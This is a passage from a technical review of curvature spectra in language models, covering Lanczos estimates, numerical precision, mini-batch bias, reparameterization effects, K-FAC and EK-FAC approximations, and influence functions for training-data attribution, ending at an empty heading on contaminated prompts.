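A very negative eigenvalue describes the loss only extremely close to the current weights, so it doesn't show that a much better model is nearby. Granziol infers that moving along the corresponding eigenvector would greatly reduce the loss, which he finds strange for a trained model. But the quadratic term alone would take a loss of 3 to zero after a step of length 0.0085, and the loss can't go below zero, so the quadratic approximation can't hold for longer steps. If a typical weight is about 0.02, the whole weight vector has a length of about 5,300, and that step is less than two millionths of it.

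The peak at zero is also weak evidence that most directions are flat. Ten steps can't distinguish zero from eigenvalues much smaller than about 800, so a long tail of gradually shrinking eigenvalues would produce the same peak.

Granziol and Juarev also found very large negative eigenvalues in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model. They take these as a sign that the model has not memorized the text, and suggest that this may be evidence about hallucination, since a model can recall unmemorized text only imperfectly. They call the result only indicative because they don't know what OpenAI trained the model on and lacked the resources to repeat the measurement with more text.

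Negative eigenvalues of H imply that the model has memorized its data imperfectly, because they can come only from the residual term R, which vanishes when the model predicts every token with certainty. But any language model is uncertain about some tokens in ordinary text, and Cai and colleagues found negative eigenvalues throughout the pretraining of models with up to 787 million parameters. The presence of negative eigenvalues therefore can't identify the models that hallucinate more.

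Purely positive curvature also wouldn't show that a model had memorized its data. A model with a single weight that gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads has a curvature of 0.25 but has memorized nothing. Testing the proposed link to hallucination would require comparing models or texts with different hallucination rates, which ten Lanczos steps on one model can't do.

Granziol and Juarev also conclude that curvature becomes more stable as models grow. They base this on two models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B, which is too few to establish a trend.

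### Twelve hundred steps on a small model

Meterez and colleagues trained their 150-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens, with batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences. They measured H and G at 10%, 50% and 100% of training, both directly and after rescaling by the preconditioner of Adam, the optimizer they used. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, and these divisors make up the preconditioner.

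The vocabulary was limited to 8,192 tokens so that the embedding and unembedding matrices would make up about 10% of the parameters, as in many larger models. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, they would have made up 40%.

**The head of the spectrum.** At batch sizes of 1 and 64, the spectrum changes shape at about the 8,192nd eigenvalue, which matches the vocabulary size. The eigenvectors before that point lie mostly in the unembedding matrix. Image classifiers show a similar pattern, with roughly one outlier eigenvalue per class. Thousands of the sharpest directions seem to affect how the model scores individual tokens, so a search for circuits in the attention heads or MLPs might work better if it excludes the unembedding matrix.

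**The tail.** Beyond the head, the eigenvalues follow a power law, λᵢ ∝ i^(−a), where i is the rank. The exponent a is about 0.96 for G and 0.65 for H. A tenfold increase in rank therefore divides the eigenvalue by about 9 for G and 4.5 for H. Between ranks 100,000 and 10 million, the tail of G had nearly the same shape at every batch size, with or without Adam's preconditioner.

With an exponent just below 1, each tenfold range of ranks contributes about 10% more to the trace of G than the one before, so the tail never becomes negligible within the measured range. Low-rank approximations fail on tails this heavy.

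The tail eigenvectors are also hard to interpret. Meterez and colleagues found that each layer type's share of a tail eigenvector's squared length is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in that layer type. A random direction would have the same shares, so these shares don't help explain what a tail direction does.

A second Lanczos run, started from the gradient instead of a random vector, showed how much the loss could still fall along each eigenvector. In a quadratic approximation, moving along the i-th eigenvector uᵢ can reduce the loss by up to (uᵢ·g)²/(2λᵢ), where g is the gradient and λᵢ is the eigenvalue. With Adam's preconditioner applied, this quantity fell only as i^(−0.1) to i^(−0.2) in the tail of G, and as i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.6) for H. At an exponent of −0.15, the total possible reduction in each tenfold range of ranks is about seven times that in the range before.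 Much of the remaining possible improvement therefore seems to be spread across a very large number of low-curvature directions.

Meterez and colleagues checked these results unusually thoroughly. They computed Gauss-Radau error bands and tested the method on four artificial matrices with known spectra, two with power-law spectra and two with spectra imitating the measured ones. The relative error stayed small deep into the tail. They also found no significant difference between using 10 million and 100 million tokens, but they show that comparison only for the preconditioned G at the end of training, so it is unclear how much the extreme eigenvalues of H depend on the text. The experiments also cover only one architecture and one model size.

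*WinQ* studies models trained to work with weights of only 1 to 4 bits. In its 3-bit model, the share of Hessian eigenvalues between −0.001 and 0.001 rose from 7% to 41% during training, and the share reached 55% in the 2-bit model and 63% in the 1-bit model. These figures call for caution. The largest eigenvalue of the 3-bit model was about 6 in magnitude, so a run of 100 steps would resolve eigenvalues down to 0.0006 at best, and the resolution is worse for a Hessian's small eigenvalues.

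The reported shares may therefore depend heavily on whether the Ritz values near zero fell just inside or just outside the window. A fixed window also contains more eigenvalues when the whole spectrum shrinks. The largest eigenvalues are more reliable. Their magnitude fell from 6.2 in the 3-bit model to 1.6 in the 2-bit model and 0.9 in the 1-bit model.

### The same depth at 70 billion parameters

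Repeating the deep measurement on a 70-billion-parameter model would mean keeping 1,200 Lanczos vectors with 70 billion entries each. In float32, that takes

1,200 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 4 bytes = 336 terabytes.

This would fill the memory of 4,200 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, and leave no room for the model.

Computing time is much less of a problem. A gradient takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations for 10 million tokens. A finite-difference Hessian product takes two gradients, so 1,200 products take 1.0 × 10²² operations. Differentiating twice instead would raise this to 1.5 × 10²². Two rounds of reorthogonalization at each step add about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in total.

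Training such a model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so computing the spectrum would take roughly 0.2% as many. If each of the 4,200 GPUs performed 10¹⁴ operations a second, they would finish the finite-difference products in about seven hours, so memory is the first obstacle.

Granziol and Juarev suggest moving part of the basis to ordinary computer memory or disk. But every new vector has to be compared with all the earlier ones, so two rounds of reorthogonalization per step would require reading about 400,000 terabytes over the whole run. At one terabyte per second, this would take nearly five days, which is slow but possible for a single checkpoint.

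Running fewer steps reduces memory proportionally, but resolution falls faster. A run of 100 steps would need 28 terabytes of memory, or 350 GPUs, and could resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/10,000 of the largest. This would be far more informative than ten steps, and enough to test whether the head of a large model's spectrum has a different shape from the tail. Following the tail as far as the small-model study did would still take the full number of steps.

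### How precisely to store the basis

Storing each number in 16 bits instead of 32 would halve the memory, but results differ between the two common 16-bit formats, bfloat16 and fp16. Granziol and Juarev compared bfloat16 with float32 storage on Pythia-160M, using full reorthogonalization. They stored only the basis vectors in bfloat16 and kept the other Lanczos arithmetic in float32. The spectra were nearly the same, apart from slightly broader outliers at one finite-difference step size, and they concluded that bfloat16 is sufficient. Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy with fp16.

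The difference is not that fp16 is the cruder format. Its rounding error is at most about 0.05% of a number's size, against 0.4% for bfloat16. A better explanation is the depth of the run. If rounding limits the accuracy to about the same fraction of the largest eigenvalue, then extra steps stop helping once 1/k² falls below that fraction:

| Format | Largest relative rounding error | Steps at which 1/k² reaches it |
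|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.0039 | 16 |
| fp16 | 0.00049 | 45 |
| float32 | 0.00000006 | about 4,100 |

This is only a rough guide, since rounding errors in millions of entries partly cancel, but it fits both findings. Granziol and Juarev judged their spectra mainly by the isolated outliers, which need little precision. At 1,200 steps, the aim is to resolve eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than the largest, far below the rounding error of either 16-bit format. The table would also explain why Meterez and colleagues gained nothing by going from 32 to 64 bits.

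Bfloat16 is a reasonable choice for finding outliers, but a study of the tail should use float32. In large models, unit vectors would also have to be scaled up before being stored in fp16. A typical entry of a unit vector with 70 billion entries is about 0.000004, which is below the range in which fp16 keeps its full precision.

### Mini-batches exaggerate the extremes

An analyst usually wants the eigenvalues of the Hessian averaged over all the data the model might see, but computes them from a sample of text. Even if the calculation is exact, the largest eigenvalue of the sample Hessian is too high on average, and the smallest is too low.

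To see why, let u be the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue of the full Hessian H, and let H_B be the Hessian on a random batch. Averaged over batches, uᵀH_Bu equals λ_min(H). But each batch has its own most negative direction, where its curvature is at least as negative as it is along u. Hence

average of λ_min(H_B) ≤ λ_min(H).

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which also implies that the largest eigenvalue of a batch's Hessian is too large on average. For example, suppose half of all batches have the Hessian diag(1, −1) and the other half have diag(−1, 1). The average Hessian is zero, but every batch has eigenvalues of 1 and −1. More Lanczos steps can't correct this, because they only bring the estimate closer to the extreme eigenvalues of the batch's Hessian.

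Cai and colleagues tested how much the choice of batch affects the measured spectrum of a language model. They ran Lanczos on the Adam-preconditioned Hessian for ten random batches at the same checkpoint. The largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector were similar in all ten. The smallest eigenvalue varied substantially, and its eigenvectors from different batches were nearly perpendicular, so the most negative direction measured on a single batch depended more on that batch than on the model.

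Small errors in the entries of a very large matrix can add up to large errors in its eigenvalues. Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021), in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*, quote the standard result that the eigenvalues of a symmetric P × P matrix of independent random entries with standard deviation σ extend to about ±2σ√P. In the Hessian of a model with 12 billion weights, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.00001 would create eigenvalues as large as about ±2.2. Errors in a real Hessian are not independent, so this is only a guide.

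The formula also provides a test for sampling error. Using four times as much text halves σ, which halves any eigenvalues that come from sampling error but leaves real ones about the same. Granziol ran a similar test on Pythia-12B, whose training data is public. On text from its training set, the negative eigenvalues disappeared with a larger sample. On Wikipedia text from another dataset, the eigenvalues shrank, but large negative ones remained. Some of the negative curvature was therefore a sampling effect, and some depended on the kind of text.

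That is another reason to doubt strong conclusions from the spectra of the 70- and 120-billion-parameter models, which were computed on text that may differ from the training data. But Granziol found that the 70-billion-parameter model's negative outliers persisted with somewhat larger samples, within the limits of his computing budget. Granziol and Juarev saw no meaningful change in the spectrum of Pythia-160M when they used 30 times as much text. The formula may explain why this smaller model was less sensitive to the amount of text than Pythia-12B, because its false eigenvalues would be nearly nine times smaller for the same error per entry.

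To avoid the bias, Cai and colleagues estimate the smallest eigenvalue with a fresh batch at every step. They start from a vector x and repeatedly replace it with

x − η(H_B + cI)x,

where η is a small step size, I is the identity matrix and c is a trial value. (The full version also includes Adam's preconditioner and weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero.) On average, the vector evolves as if every batch had the full Hessian. If H has an eigenvalue below −c, the vector's component along that eigenvector grows, and otherwise it doesn't. By trying different values of c and halving the search interval each time, they find the point at which growth stops.

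The method returns only the smallest eigenvalue, and it needs a starting vector that overlaps with the corresponding eigenvector. Its error bound also assumes that a negative eigenvalue exists, so the bound can't be used to prove that there is none.

With this method, Cai and colleagues examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs. The smallest eigenvalue was generally negative, but at most checkpoints its magnitude was less than a tenth of the largest eigenvalue. Meterez and colleagues, who also applied Adam's preconditioner, instead found negative eigenvalues that were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64 and significantly larger at 1,024. The eigenvectors of these outliers lay almost entirely in the input weights of the MLPs.

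The disagreement may come from sampling bias, since the second group used a fixed set of 10 million tokens, or from the treatment of rare events. If a neuron is nearly always inactive, its weights get almost no gradient, and Adam's divisor for them shrinks towards zero. When the neuron activates, dividing by this tiny number produces very large curvature. Meterez and colleagues suspect that this caused their negative outliers.

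A rare token can have the same effect through its embedding. Cai and colleagues therefore identified 72 rare tokens and removed every sequence that contained one, as well as sequences with bursts of other uncommon tokens, about 6% of the total. This makes the measurement more stable but less useful for interpretability, because it would also exclude any mechanism that responds only to a removed token.

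### Gradient covariance from too few examples

The sampling problem is more severe for the gradient covariance C, which is a sum of one term per example. Each term has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so with N examples C has at most N nonzero eigenvalues, however many weights the model has.

Suppose that a model has a billion weights and that its per-example gradients are pure noise, with independent entries of variance 1. The true covariance is the identity matrix, so every eigenvalue is 1. Now take 10,000 examples. Each gradient has a squared length of about 10⁹, and the gradients are almost perpendicular to one another. The estimated covariance then has about 10,000 eigenvalues close to

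10⁹/10⁴ = 100,000,

and all the others are zero. The trace is correct, but each nonzero eigenvalue is 100,000 times too large. The spectrum appears to show 10,000 important directions when there are none.

A real direction has to be very strong to stand out. Suppose that the gradients also vary along one fixed direction u, with variance s. When the estimate combines the N gradients to line up their components along u, the signal has a squared length of about Ns and the noise about P, where P is the number of weights. The share of the estimated eigenvector that really points along u is therefore about

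Ns/(Ns + P).

With 10,000 examples and a billion weights, s has to be 100,000 times the noise variance for this share to reach one half. The problem is milder in practice if most of the noise lies in a few directions, because the dimension of the noise then replaces P.

Two checks can separate noise from real structure. Doubling the number of examples should halve the eigenvalues that come from noise and leave the strong real ones nearly unchanged. Computing C on two separate halves of the data should give similar eigenvectors for real directions and nearly perpendicular ones for noise.

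The runs in the table at the start of this section all measured H or G, so none of them gives a spectrum of C. C may not have the power-law tail found in G. Meterez and colleagues used 10 million tokens in sequences of 1,024, or about 9,800 sequences. If each sequence counts as one example, C has at most about 9,800 nonzero eigenvalues, while the common tail they found in G starts around rank 100,000. Counting each token as an example would raise the limit to 10 million.

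G has no such limit here, because each token contributes up to 8,191 directions, one fewer than the size of the vocabulary. Over 10 million tokens, this comes to far more directions than the model has weights. This may partly explain why the spectrum of G barely changed with ten times as much text.

Adam already stores a running average of each weight's squared batch gradient. These averages estimate the diagonal of the uncentred covariance of the batch gradients, so summing them estimates its trace with almost no extra computation. They don't determine how the trace is divided among the eigenvalues.

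### Curvature depends on the coordinates

The last source of error is that different weights can produce exactly the same function but have different curvature. This error would remain even with unlimited data and exact arithmetic.

In the two-weight network f = w₁·w₂, every pair of the form (α, 1/α) gives the output 1. The derivatives of the output with respect to the two weights are 1/α and α, so the tangent kernel, and with it the nonzero eigenvalue of G, is

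α² + 1/α².

This is 2 for α = 1 and 100.01 for α = 10. The leading eigenvector of G also changes. It is split equally between the weights when α = 1, but lies almost entirely on w₂ when α = 10 and on w₁ when α = 0.1. An analyst using this eigenvector to judge which weight matters more would get three different answers for the same function.

Transformers can be rescaled in the same way. Doubling an attention head's value matrix and halving its output matrix leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but it divides the value matrix's contribution to the trace of G by four and multiplies the output matrix's contribution by four.

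Rescaling weights can also change how the tangent kernel ranks examples, even when the network's function stays the same. In the network f = w₁w₂a + w₃w₄b, suppose one example activates only a and another activates only b. If w₁ = w₂ = 1 and w₃ = w₄ = √2, the kernel has eigenvalues 2 and 4, and the second example ranks first. Changing w₁ to 10 and w₂ to 0.1 leaves the function unchanged but raises the first example's eigenvalue from 2 to 100.01, so that example now ranks first.

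If a rescaling D of the weights never changes the function, the Hessian at the rescaled weights is D⁻¹HD⁻¹. It still has as many positive, negative and zero eigenvalues as H, so rescaling can't create or remove negative curvature, but it can change its size relative to the positive curvature. In the two-weight network with target y = 0, the eigenvalues of H are 3 and −1 for α = 1, but about 100.04 and −0.03 for α = 10. The ratio of negative to positive curvature falls from a third to 0.0003.

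Power laws are more robust than individual eigenvalues. If a rescaling multiplies or divides each weight by at most a factor of c, it changes each eigenvalue by at most a factor of c². A moderate rescaling can therefore shift or slightly bend a spectrum, but it can't hide a trend over several orders of magnitude.

Adam's preconditioner is one choice of coordinates, which stretches the axes of weight space according to the size of recent gradients. These coordinates suit the study of training because Adam takes its steps in them, but they only partly remove the dependence on scale. In the two-weight network with an error of 1, Adam's divisors are about 1/α and α, and the nonzero eigenvalue of G becomes α + 1/α. For α = 10 that is 10.1, compared with 100.01 without the preconditioner, but it is still about five times the value at α = 1.

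The choice also affects what the measured spectra seem to show. The vocabulary-sized head in the small model disappeared at a batch size of 1,024. Meterez and colleagues attribute this to Adam's preconditioner, which they think can almost completely cancel the unembedding curvature when batches are large. Even their unpreconditioned matrices include a scale factor for each type of layer, taken from a scheme for setting learning rates, so their eigenvalues can't be compared directly with those from the 70- and 120-billion-parameter models.

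In practice, scales vary less than they could in theory, because training does not choose them at random. Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, which for the pair (α, 1/α) is smallest at α = 1. Two checkpoints from one training run usually have similar scales, so comparing them is safer than comparing different models or layers. When comparing different models or layers, an analyst can apply a few rescalings that leave the function unchanged and check whether the ranking of components stays the same.

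## Kronecker and block-diagonal approximations, and influence functions

Random probes and sketches describe a curvature matrix G, but some methods have to invert it. An influence score, for instance, requires G⁻¹g for a particular gradient g, which for a large model means solving a system with billions of unknowns. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015, makes the matrix easy to invert by discarding most of the interactions between weights.

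### K-FAC for one linear layer

A linear layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W to produce s = Wa. Let b be the gradient of the loss with respect to s, which backpropagation computes anyway. By the chain rule, the gradient for W is baᵀ, so the weight from input j to output i has the gradient aⱼbᵢ. Stacking the columns of this matrix gives the vector a ⊗ b, where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of the first factor by the whole of the second. The layer's block of the Fisher matrix is then

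E[(a ⊗ b)(a ⊗ b)ᵀ] = E[aaᵀ ⊗ bbᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[bbᵀ] = A ⊗ B.

A is the uncentred covariance of the layer's inputs, and B is that of its output gradients. The labels come from the model's own probabilities, so with cross-entropy loss this is also a block of G.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. Its block of G would take about 1,100 terabytes, while A and B together take 134 megabytes. The inverse is also easy to compute, because (A ⊗ B)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ B⁻¹. To apply the inverse to a gradient, a program arranges the gradient as a matrix V of the same shape as W and computes B⁻¹VA⁻¹.

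### The three assumptions

**Replacing the Hessian H with G drops the residual term R.** Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Hessians Matter* that for piecewise-linear activation functions, R is zero within each layer's own block and nonzero only between layers. In the two-weight network, for example, the residual appears only in the entries that couple w₁ to w₂. If an approximation already ignores the coupling between layers, replacing H with G adds no further error for such networks. Transformers contain softmax attention and usually smooth activation functions, so replacing H with G and ignoring the coupling between layers cause separate errors.

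K-FAC assumes that **layers don't interact**, so it sets to zero every block of G that couples two weight matrices. Such a block is large when changes to the two matrices move the model's outputs in similar ways. In the two-weight network, where each weight is its own layer, K-FAC replaces [[1, 1], [1, 1]] with the identity matrix. The eigenvalues change from 2 and 0 to 1 and 1, so the approximation has no flat direction.

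**K-FAC assumes that inputs and output gradients are independent.** It replaces the average of a product with a product of averages, which is valid only under this assumption. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. On 60% of examples, only input 1 is active and only output 1 has a gradient; on the other 40%, only input 2 is active and only output 2 has a gradient. If all the nonzero values are 1, the true curvature is 0.6 for the weight from input 1 to output 1, 0.4 for the weight from input 2 to output 2, and zero for the other two weights. K-FAC gives 0.36 and 0.16 for the first two weights and 0.24 for each of the others, so it assigns nearly half the layer's curvature to weights whose true curvature is zero.

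The approximation needs a further assumption when a weight matrix acts at many positions. For convolution layers, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists, as one of the extra simplifications, that derivatives at different positions are uncorrelated. A transformer layer has a similar problem because it applies the same weights to every token.

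### What EK-FAC corrects

The eigenvectors of A ⊗ B are Kronecker products of the eigenvectors of A and B, and its eigenvalues are products of their eigenvalues. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors but replaces each eigenvalue with the average squared gradient along its eigenvector, measured in a second pass over the data. In the example with two inputs and two outputs, this recovers the eigenvalues 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0 exactly.

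The new eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of the layer's gradient, which is the true trace of its block, so EK-FAC gets each layer's share of the total curvature right, apart from sampling error. Its eigenvectors can still be wrong. If the gradients along two of them are correlated, the true eigenvectors are mixtures of the two, which rescaling can't produce.

### Influence functions

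The formula for influence scores comes from asking how a prediction would change if a training example had been missing. Suppose training has reached a minimum θ of the average loss L. Now add ε times the loss of one training example, whose gradient is g′. At the new minimum θ(ε), the total gradient is still zero:

∇L(θ(ε)) + εg′(θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives Hθ′(0) + g′ = 0, so θ′(0) = −H⁻¹g′. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/N, and the weights then move by about (1/N)H⁻¹g′. If g is the gradient of the loss on some query, removing the example changes the query's loss by about

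(1/N) gᵀH⁻¹g′.

A positive score means that the example helped the model with the query.

For a model with a single weight θ and the loss ½(θ − y)², training on the values 0, 2, 4 and 10 gives their mean, θ = 4. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula predicts that removing this value shifts θ by −6/4 = −1.5. The true shift is −2, because the mean of the other three values is 2. With a thousand values, the error would be 0.1% of the true shift.

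Neural networks violate the assumptions behind this formula because training usually stops before it reaches a minimum and the Hessian has zero and negative eigenvalues. Practitioners therefore use the damped score gᵀ(G + μI)⁻¹g′, where the damping constant μ (λ in most papers) makes the matrix invertible. The vector (G + μI)⁻¹g′ is the displacement d that maximizes g′ᵀd − ½dᵀGd − ½μ‖d‖². The first term is the first-order increase in the example's loss, and the other two penalize changing the model's predictions and moving the weights. The damped score thus describes a local adjustment to the existing model, which can differ from the result of retraining from scratch.

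Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions to deep learning in 2017. They solved for the inverse iteratively, which can take thousands of steps for every query. EK-FAC needs only one factorization for all queries. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues used it to compute influence scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* that Grosse's team also filtered the training data by word overlap and processed queries in batches, since a full search requires a gradient for every training example.

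Influence functions became the main large-scale use of curvature partly because of this low cost, and partly because their output is a list of documents that people can read. (K-FAC has also been applied to separating memorized content from the rest of what a model's weights encode.)

### How damping hides errors

The inverse of the curvature matrix multiplies the part of a gradient along each eigenvector by 1/λ, where λ is the eigenvalue. Adding a damping constant μ changes the multiplier to 1/(λ + μ). Suppose EK-FAC estimates an eigenvalue as 0.001 when it is actually 0.0001. Without damping, the multiplier is 1,000 instead of 10,000, a factor of ten too small. With μ = 0.01, it is 91 instead of 99, an error of 8%.

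Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, derive an error bound of this kind for EK-FAC, and conclude that for large models EK-FAC is much more accurate than the iterative method. But their derivation assumes that EK-FAC has the true eigenvectors, which removes the one error that it can't correct. A bound that doesn't need this assumption is

‖(G + μI)⁻¹ − (Ĝ + μI)⁻¹‖ ≤ ‖G − Ĝ‖/μ²,

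where Ĝ is any approximation without negative eigenvalues. For μ = 0.01 and a matrix error of 0.001, the bound is 10, while the largest possible multiplier is 100. Larger damping therefore makes scores less sensitive to mistakes in both eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

### A direct test of block-diagonality

Granziol and Juarev tested how much coupling a block-diagonal approximation discards in language models. They treated each transformer layer as one block. For a random unit vector v, they computed Hv and took the part belonging to block b. They then set v to zero outside that block, computed the product again and took the same part. If H were block-diagonal, the two results would be identical, with a relative error of 0 and a cosine similarity of 1. The averages over blocks were:

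| Model | Blocks | Relative error | Cosine similarity | Length of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters, on WikiText | 28 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.082 |
| DeepSeek's code model, 1.3 billion, fine-tuned | 24 | 1.21 | 0.004 | 0.0044 |

They conclude that block-diagonal approximations can fail catastrophically. The first result shows strong coupling between blocks, but a random probe makes the coupling look stronger than it is. In the full product, each block receives its own contribution plus those of 27 others. These contributions are nearly perpendicular to one another because the probe's entries are independent, so their squared lengths add. The figures for Qwen imply that the other blocks' combined contribution is about 3 times as long as the block's own (0.94/0.31). Dividing this ratio by √27 gives 0.58, so a typical off-diagonal block has a little over half the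 norm of a diagonal one. If off-diagonal blocks had only a fifth of the norm, the relative error would still be 0.72.

Coupling of that size can still greatly affect an inverse. For example, suppose there are 28 blocks with one weight each, and the matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 everywhere else. The direction in which all the weights change equally has an eigenvalue of 1 + 27 × 0.5 = 14.5, but the block-diagonal approximation gives 1. An inverse based on the approximation would exaggerate movement along this direction by a factor of 14.5.

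The second result is harder to accept as a measurement of coupling. If a block's own contribution is perpendicular to the rest, the squares of the relative error and the cosine should add up to 1. They add up to 0.98 for Qwen but 1.47 for the code model. Taken at face value, the code model's averages mean that the block's own contribution is about 0.69 times as long as the full product but almost perpendicular to it. The other blocks would have to cancel that contribution almost exactly, which is very unlikely for a random probe.

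Independent numerical noise in the two products would explain both figures. The products are small enough for this in bfloat16, where the typical finite-difference error is larger than the length of the difference, 0.0044. The typical error in single precision is far smaller than that. They mention mixed precision when describing the fine-tuning, but don't specify the precision of this test. They attribute the final layer's much higher cosine to its having no later layers to interact with, but larger curvature in that layer would also raise the cosine by making the product larger than the noise. Repeating one masked product with a different step size would help test this, since two estimates of the same vector would also disagree if they were noisy.

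Neither result tests K-FAC directly. The experiment used H, so some of the coupling may come from R, which K-FAC drops at the first step. But K-FAC also discards coupling within each transformer layer, because each of its blocks covers a single weight matrix.

### Which approximation costs attribution the most

A large matrix error does not necessarily ruin the ranking of training examples. Hong and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, using 1,797 images of handwritten digits. For each setting, they trained about 5,000 networks on random halves of the data. They then calculated the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between the results predicted by the influence scores and the actual results.

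More accurate matrices generally gave better scores. The exact Hessian and G did best, followed by the block-diagonal version of G, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The table covers the four steps from the exact Hessian to K-FAC for a network of depth 8 and width 16. Each cell gives a step's share of the total added matrix error, then its share of the total lost LDS.

| Step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
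|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to G | 4%, 72% | 3%, 19% | 0%, 5% |
| G to block-diagonal G | 7%, 13% | 13%, 26% | 8%, 47% |
| Block-diagonal G to EK-FAC | 30%, −2% | 27%, 30% | 51%, 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60%, 18% | 58%, 24% | 41%, 39% |

According to the paper's abstract, K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues cause most of the matrix error and most of the loss in attribution quality. The table supports this for matrix error at 10 and 100 epochs, but not for attribution quality. Early in training, replacing H with G reduces attribution quality the most, although it adds little matrix error. After 1,000 epochs, ignoring the coupling between layers reduces it the most, followed by K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues. EK-FAC corrects the eigenvalues but still ignores the coupling between layers.

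These are shares of a total that shrinks during training. By 1,000 epochs all the methods performed similarly, so the 47% is a share of a small gap. Instead of using damping, Hong and colleagues discarded eigenvalues below 0.0001 in magnitude, so an eigenvalue just above that cutoff gets a multiplier of nearly 10,000. Errors in small eigenvalues therefore matter far more than they would with typical damping.

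### Improving the inverse

Wang and colleagues removed the errors of the last two assumptions together. Their method, ASTRA, starts from EK-FAC's answer x to the equation (G + μI)x = g and improves it step by step:

x ← x − α(Ĝ + μI)⁻¹[(G + μI)x − g].

The bracket is the remaining error, which the program computes from a product with the real G on a small batch. Ĝ is the EK-FAC matrix and α is a step size. Because EK-FAC rescales the error, the error shrinks at more similar rates in steep and shallow directions, and the method usually converges in fewer than 200 steps.

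Without the EK-FAC factor, α must stay below one over the largest eigenvalue, and low-curvature directions converge very slowly. Wang and colleagues show that stopping after J steps has about the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. If the largest eigenvalue is 100, this implicit damping is at least 0.1 after 1,000 steps, even if the analyst chose a much smaller μ.

ASTRA improved the LDS in almost all tests, which included GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Checking the influence scores for GPT-2 alone took 1,000 fine-tuning runs. ASTRA's LDS was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging influence scores over several trained networks often raised it to 0.6. The largest gain was on a convolutional image classifier, where the LDS of the averaged scores rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA.

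On two image datasets, Wang and colleagues also restricted the solution to eigenvectors with eigenvalues above a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Leaving out the low-curvature directions clearly reduced the LDS. Heavy damping therefore hides EK-FAC's errors partly by discarding directions that help predict the effect of retraining.

### Do the influential examples contain the right content?

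LDS measures predictions about random halves of a dataset, but interpretability researchers more often want to know whether the top ten documents explain a behaviour. *Under the Influence*, from November 2026, tests this on GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers removed every sentence they could find with a given property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained a second model on the rest. They then took the test questions that only the model trained on all the data answered correctly, and checked whether the most influential sentences had that property.

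To isolate it, they ranked sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct sentence and on a minimally changed incorrect one. For the model trained on the most text, the best method's share of correct sentences in the top ten was:

- 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars";
- up to 51% for certain question constructions and for words such as "anymore" that need a negation;
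- 30% for reflexives such as "himself";
- 35% for facts, or 26% in a model trained on Wikipedia.

BM25, a standard keyword search, scored 100% on reflexives and matched the best influence method on the question constructions. It did worse on the rest, though ranking by difference put it at a disadvantage on facts by reducing the search to the name of the answer.

Many of the apparent misses were related to the question. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may well have helped the model with "the boy hurt himself". The results for facts are more troubling, because for the Wikipedia model 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two entities and 19% mentioned both. Retraining suggests that how models learn facts partly explains this. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by only 3 to 4 percentage points, so the model could evidently answer many of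 the questions from other evidence.

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions. For facts, it came close to TrackStar, which uses the empirical Fisher matrix of compressed gradients. Ignoring curvature gave the worst results. EK-FAC's correction barely changed average precision, which was 56.1% with it and 55.9% without it at a damping of 0.1, and 55.4% and 55.0% at 0.01. This is consistent with damping hiding eigenvalue errors, but the gradients were also randomly projected and normalized, which could also mask a difference. Each model came from a single training run, so small gaps between methods mean little.

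### Adding up scores for a group

Even a perfect inverse leaves a problem when an analyst asks about many examples at once. If two documents state the same rare fact, removing either one may change little, while removing both deletes the fact. Ordinary influence scores simply add up. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for every pair of examples:

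(1/N) gᵀu + (1/2N²) uᵀH_q u, where u = Σ H⁻¹g′ over the group.

H_q is the Hessian of the query's loss. The second term is positive for a pair of examples whose removal shifts the query's loss in similar ways, and can be negative for a pair with opposing effects.

They compared the two formulas with retraining on groups of deliberately similar examples, in six combinations of dataset and small model. The correction gave the best rank correlation in all six, with gains of up to 0.67. In some cases the ordinary sum had almost no correlation with the true effect.

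Heo and colleagues also used influence scores to choose 5% of a pool of 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The model's average score over seven tasks was 63.0 with random examples, 57.3 with the highest-scoring examples under ordinary influence scores, and 66.9 with the correction. On a set of school mathematics problems, selecting by ordinary scores reduced accuracy from 47% to 19%. The highest-scoring examples tend to resemble one another, so they can make a poor training set even if each score is accurate.

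### Detecting contaminated prompts

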